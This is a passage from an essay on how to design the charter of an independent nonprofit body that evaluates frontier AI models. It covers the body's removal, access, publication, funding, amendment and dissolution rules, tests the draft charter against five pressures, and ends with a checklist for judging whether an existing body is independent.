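Who chooses the independent members also matters. In 2007 the Massachusetts securities regulator argued that FINRA's public governors should come from outside groups, such as the Consumer Federation of America, instead of the existing boards. An AI body could spread the choice among several groups so that no one could control it by capturing just one of them.

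### Removal, access, publication and job moves

At FINRA, two-thirds of the governors can remove a colleague for any reason they think affects the organisation's best interests. With 22 governors, that takes 15 votes. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a majority of the other members remove a member, which means four of six on a seven-person board. Both rules keep the decision away from funders and politicians, but either would let a large enough majority remove a dissenter. A safer charter would list the grounds for removal, such as leaking secrets or hiding a conflict of interest, and have an outside arbitrator confirm that one applies. It would also fix governors' pay for their term and draw it from a common fund.

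The charter needs to define access just as precisely, because labs can later narrow the access they promised, as Mowshowitz says OpenAI did after promising employee-level access. A charter can either list what evaluators may see or let them see everything the lab's own safety staff can, apart from listed exceptions. The second is better for a fast-moving lab, since a list of what they may see would soon omit new systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing every limit on access so that exceptions can't grow unnoticed.

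The main choice about publication is whether the lab must approve the report or can only reply to it. Under the term sheet, the lab being assessed sees the text before publication, and the body publishes the lab's reply unchanged beside the findings. No other funder sees the text early. This gives the lab a chance to correct errors without letting it negotiate the conclusions. The body would also publish a yearly account of its own funding, decisions and mistakes.

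Anthropic's rule bars evaluators from owning shares in the lab, and the charter should extend it to governors. Anyone who discusses a job with a lab should report it and stop working on that lab immediately. Nguyen and colleagues want evaluation to be a career instead of a step toward a job at a lab, and suggest scholarships for people who promise to work in it. These would help recruit beginners but wouldn't keep experienced staff once labs offered several times their pay.

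### Amendment and dissolution

Any 25 member firms can propose a change to FINRA's by-laws. Under FINRA's *Article XVI Procedure for Adopting Amendments to By-Laws*, the change then needs approval from a majority of the governors, a majority of the firms that vote, and the SEC. This protects the firms well, but if an AI body with six member labs copied it, three of them could veto every reform. The body's charter could instead make the labs' vote advisory and give outsiders a veto over changes to the most important clauses, much as the founders share was meant to protect Reuters.

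Rosenbacke and colleagues would close their body after two years if no lab or fund had taken part, and have it say so publicly. A closing date makes sense because an ignored body that stays open might give the impression that somebody is checking. But labs could then force the body to close by ignoring it for two years. A better rule would close it unless the independent governors voted to continue and published their reasons.

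Members shouldn't receive anything when the body closes. If six labs could split a $60 million reserve equally, each would gain $10 million and save its yearly fee by shutting down the body that evaluates it. The money should go to another nonprofit evaluator, and the records to an archive that can protect them.

### A model charter

The draft charter below is for a nonprofit that evaluates models from six labs and can't fine anyone or block a launch. The nonprofit is a mixed form because the government names some of its governors and can veto amendments, but can't dismiss anyone.

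| Clause | Draft |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Test the most capable models and tell the public what they can do and how they fail |
| Membership and exit | Open to any frontier developer; a year's notice to leave, and no exit during an evaluation |
| Money | Equal contributions, each lab always committed for three more years; nobody pays more than 20%; a reserve of six months' spending |
| Board | Ten independent governors and three elected by the labs, with one of the three seats for newer labs |
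| Appointment | The government names two independents; groups representing insurers, hospitals, scientists and consumers name two each; single five-year terms, two ending each year |
| Removal | Listed grounds, nine votes from the other twelve governors, and an arbitrator's agreement |
| Access | Whatever the lab's own safety staff can see, apart from published exceptions; an arbitrator settles disputes within ten days |
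| Publication | A chief evaluator with a fixed term publishes on a date set at the start; the lab sees the report two weeks early and may reply |
| Conflicts and job moves | No shares in labs; a paid year's wait before joining one |
| Amendment | Seven independents, the government and three of the four outside groups must agree; labs give advice |
| Dissolution | The body closes after five years unless the independents vote to continue; members receive nothing |

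Industry would need the votes of four of the ten independents to win, and no appointer names more than two of them. The chief evaluator is the person most exposed to pressure, so the board should be able to dismiss the evaluator only by the same procedure that protects governors.

### Five pressures

Suppose a lab shuts the evaluators out a month before a launch. The access clause sends the dispute to the arbitrator, who has ten days to decide it. The exit clause keeps the lab a member for another year, and the money clause keeps it paying for three years. If the lab still refuses access, the chief evaluator reports the refusal on the planned date and says there wasn't enough evidence for a verdict. A court might later award damages, but probably not in time to test the model before launch, and the charter can't physically give evaluators access to the lab's servers. Rosenbacke and colleagues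 hope that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers will insist on supervision, but admit that this will bind only willing labs. They think a law is necessary for the rest.

A government request to hold back a report is easier to resist than an order. The publication clause is enough to resist a request, because the board has no vote on the report and the two government-named governors can't stop it. The charter could allow a short delay for particular passages, as long as the body announced the delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar rule for military AI programmes, which could classify a record's contents but never its existence. But a lawful secrecy order overrides any charter, and staff with security clearances could go to prison for ignoring one. The order might even forbid them to mention it. The best protection is to announce each evaluation and its publication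 date at the start, so that everyone can see when a report fails to appear. The charter doesn't stop the government from retaliating by withholding secret information that evaluators need for some tests.

The money clause deals with the loss of the largest funder. Six labs that pay equally contribute just under 17% each, so if one leaves, the other five can cover the whole budget by paying 20% each, which is the cap. The departing lab's three remaining payments give them plenty of time to adjust. If a second lab leaves, the other four can pay only 80% without breaking the cap, so the body must find an outside donor for the rest or shrink. It shouldn't lift the cap in a hurry, since that is when a large funder could demand the most in return. If all the labs leave, only a compulsory levy would keep the body going. Thomas would have the law set a minimum levy as well as a maximum, so that nobody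 could approve a budget too small for the body to do its work.

Pressure would probably be strongest when a damaging finding comes just before a share sale. Suppose a lab is about to raise $50 billion, and the report would lower the price by 2%. Delaying the report is then worth $1 billion to the lab, or more than eight years of a $120 million annual budget. The publication clause helps because the chief evaluator sets the date before anyone knows the result. It also protects the evaluator from being accused of timing the report to hurt the sale.

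During the two-week preview, some of the lab's staff will know something that investors don't. The contract should ban everyone who sees the draft from trading the lab's shares, and let the evaluator publish at once if the lab releases its own version first. But if the sale closes on Monday and the report is due on Friday, investors will buy without seeing it unless the lab tells them. Securities law may require the lab to tell them, but the charter can't. The charter also can't stop investors who lose money from suing, since they never signed it. The reserve would cover the defence of one lawsuit, but not of many.

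Finally, suppose all six labs vote to let the board approve every report before publication. Under the amendment clause, their vote is only advisory. They would need the support of seven independents, and because two of those seats end each year, replacing that many would take four years. They would also need the government and three of the outside groups to agree. Any of these might do so for its own reasons, as the Reuters trustees did when they waived their ownership cap. No clause prevents the labs from giving a year's notice together and founding a friendlier body, as the Associated Press's members did after they lost in court in 1900. The old body would keep its name, records and reserve, and could keep testing models that anyone can buy, but it would lose access to everything else unless a law made membership compulsory.

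### A checklist for an existing body

Rosenbacke and colleagues test independence by asking who can remove a member and who pays them. These questions should come first for any shared body, and readers should be able to answer most of the others from its charter and accounts.

- Who can remove a board member, and on what grounds?
- Who pays the board members, and can the payer stop before their terms end?
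- How many independent governors would have to switch sides, or miss a meeting, for the labs to win a vote?
- Who chose the independent governors, and what do they and their employers earn from labs or own in them now?
- How much of the budget comes from the largest funder, and how much notice must it give?
- Which systems has a lab refused to show the body, and did the body publish the refusal?
- Who can delay or change a report after the evaluators finish it?
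- Can a lab leave in the middle of an evaluation?
- Who can amend the charter, and which outsider can block the change?
- When did the body last publish something that one of its funders wanted to keep quiet?
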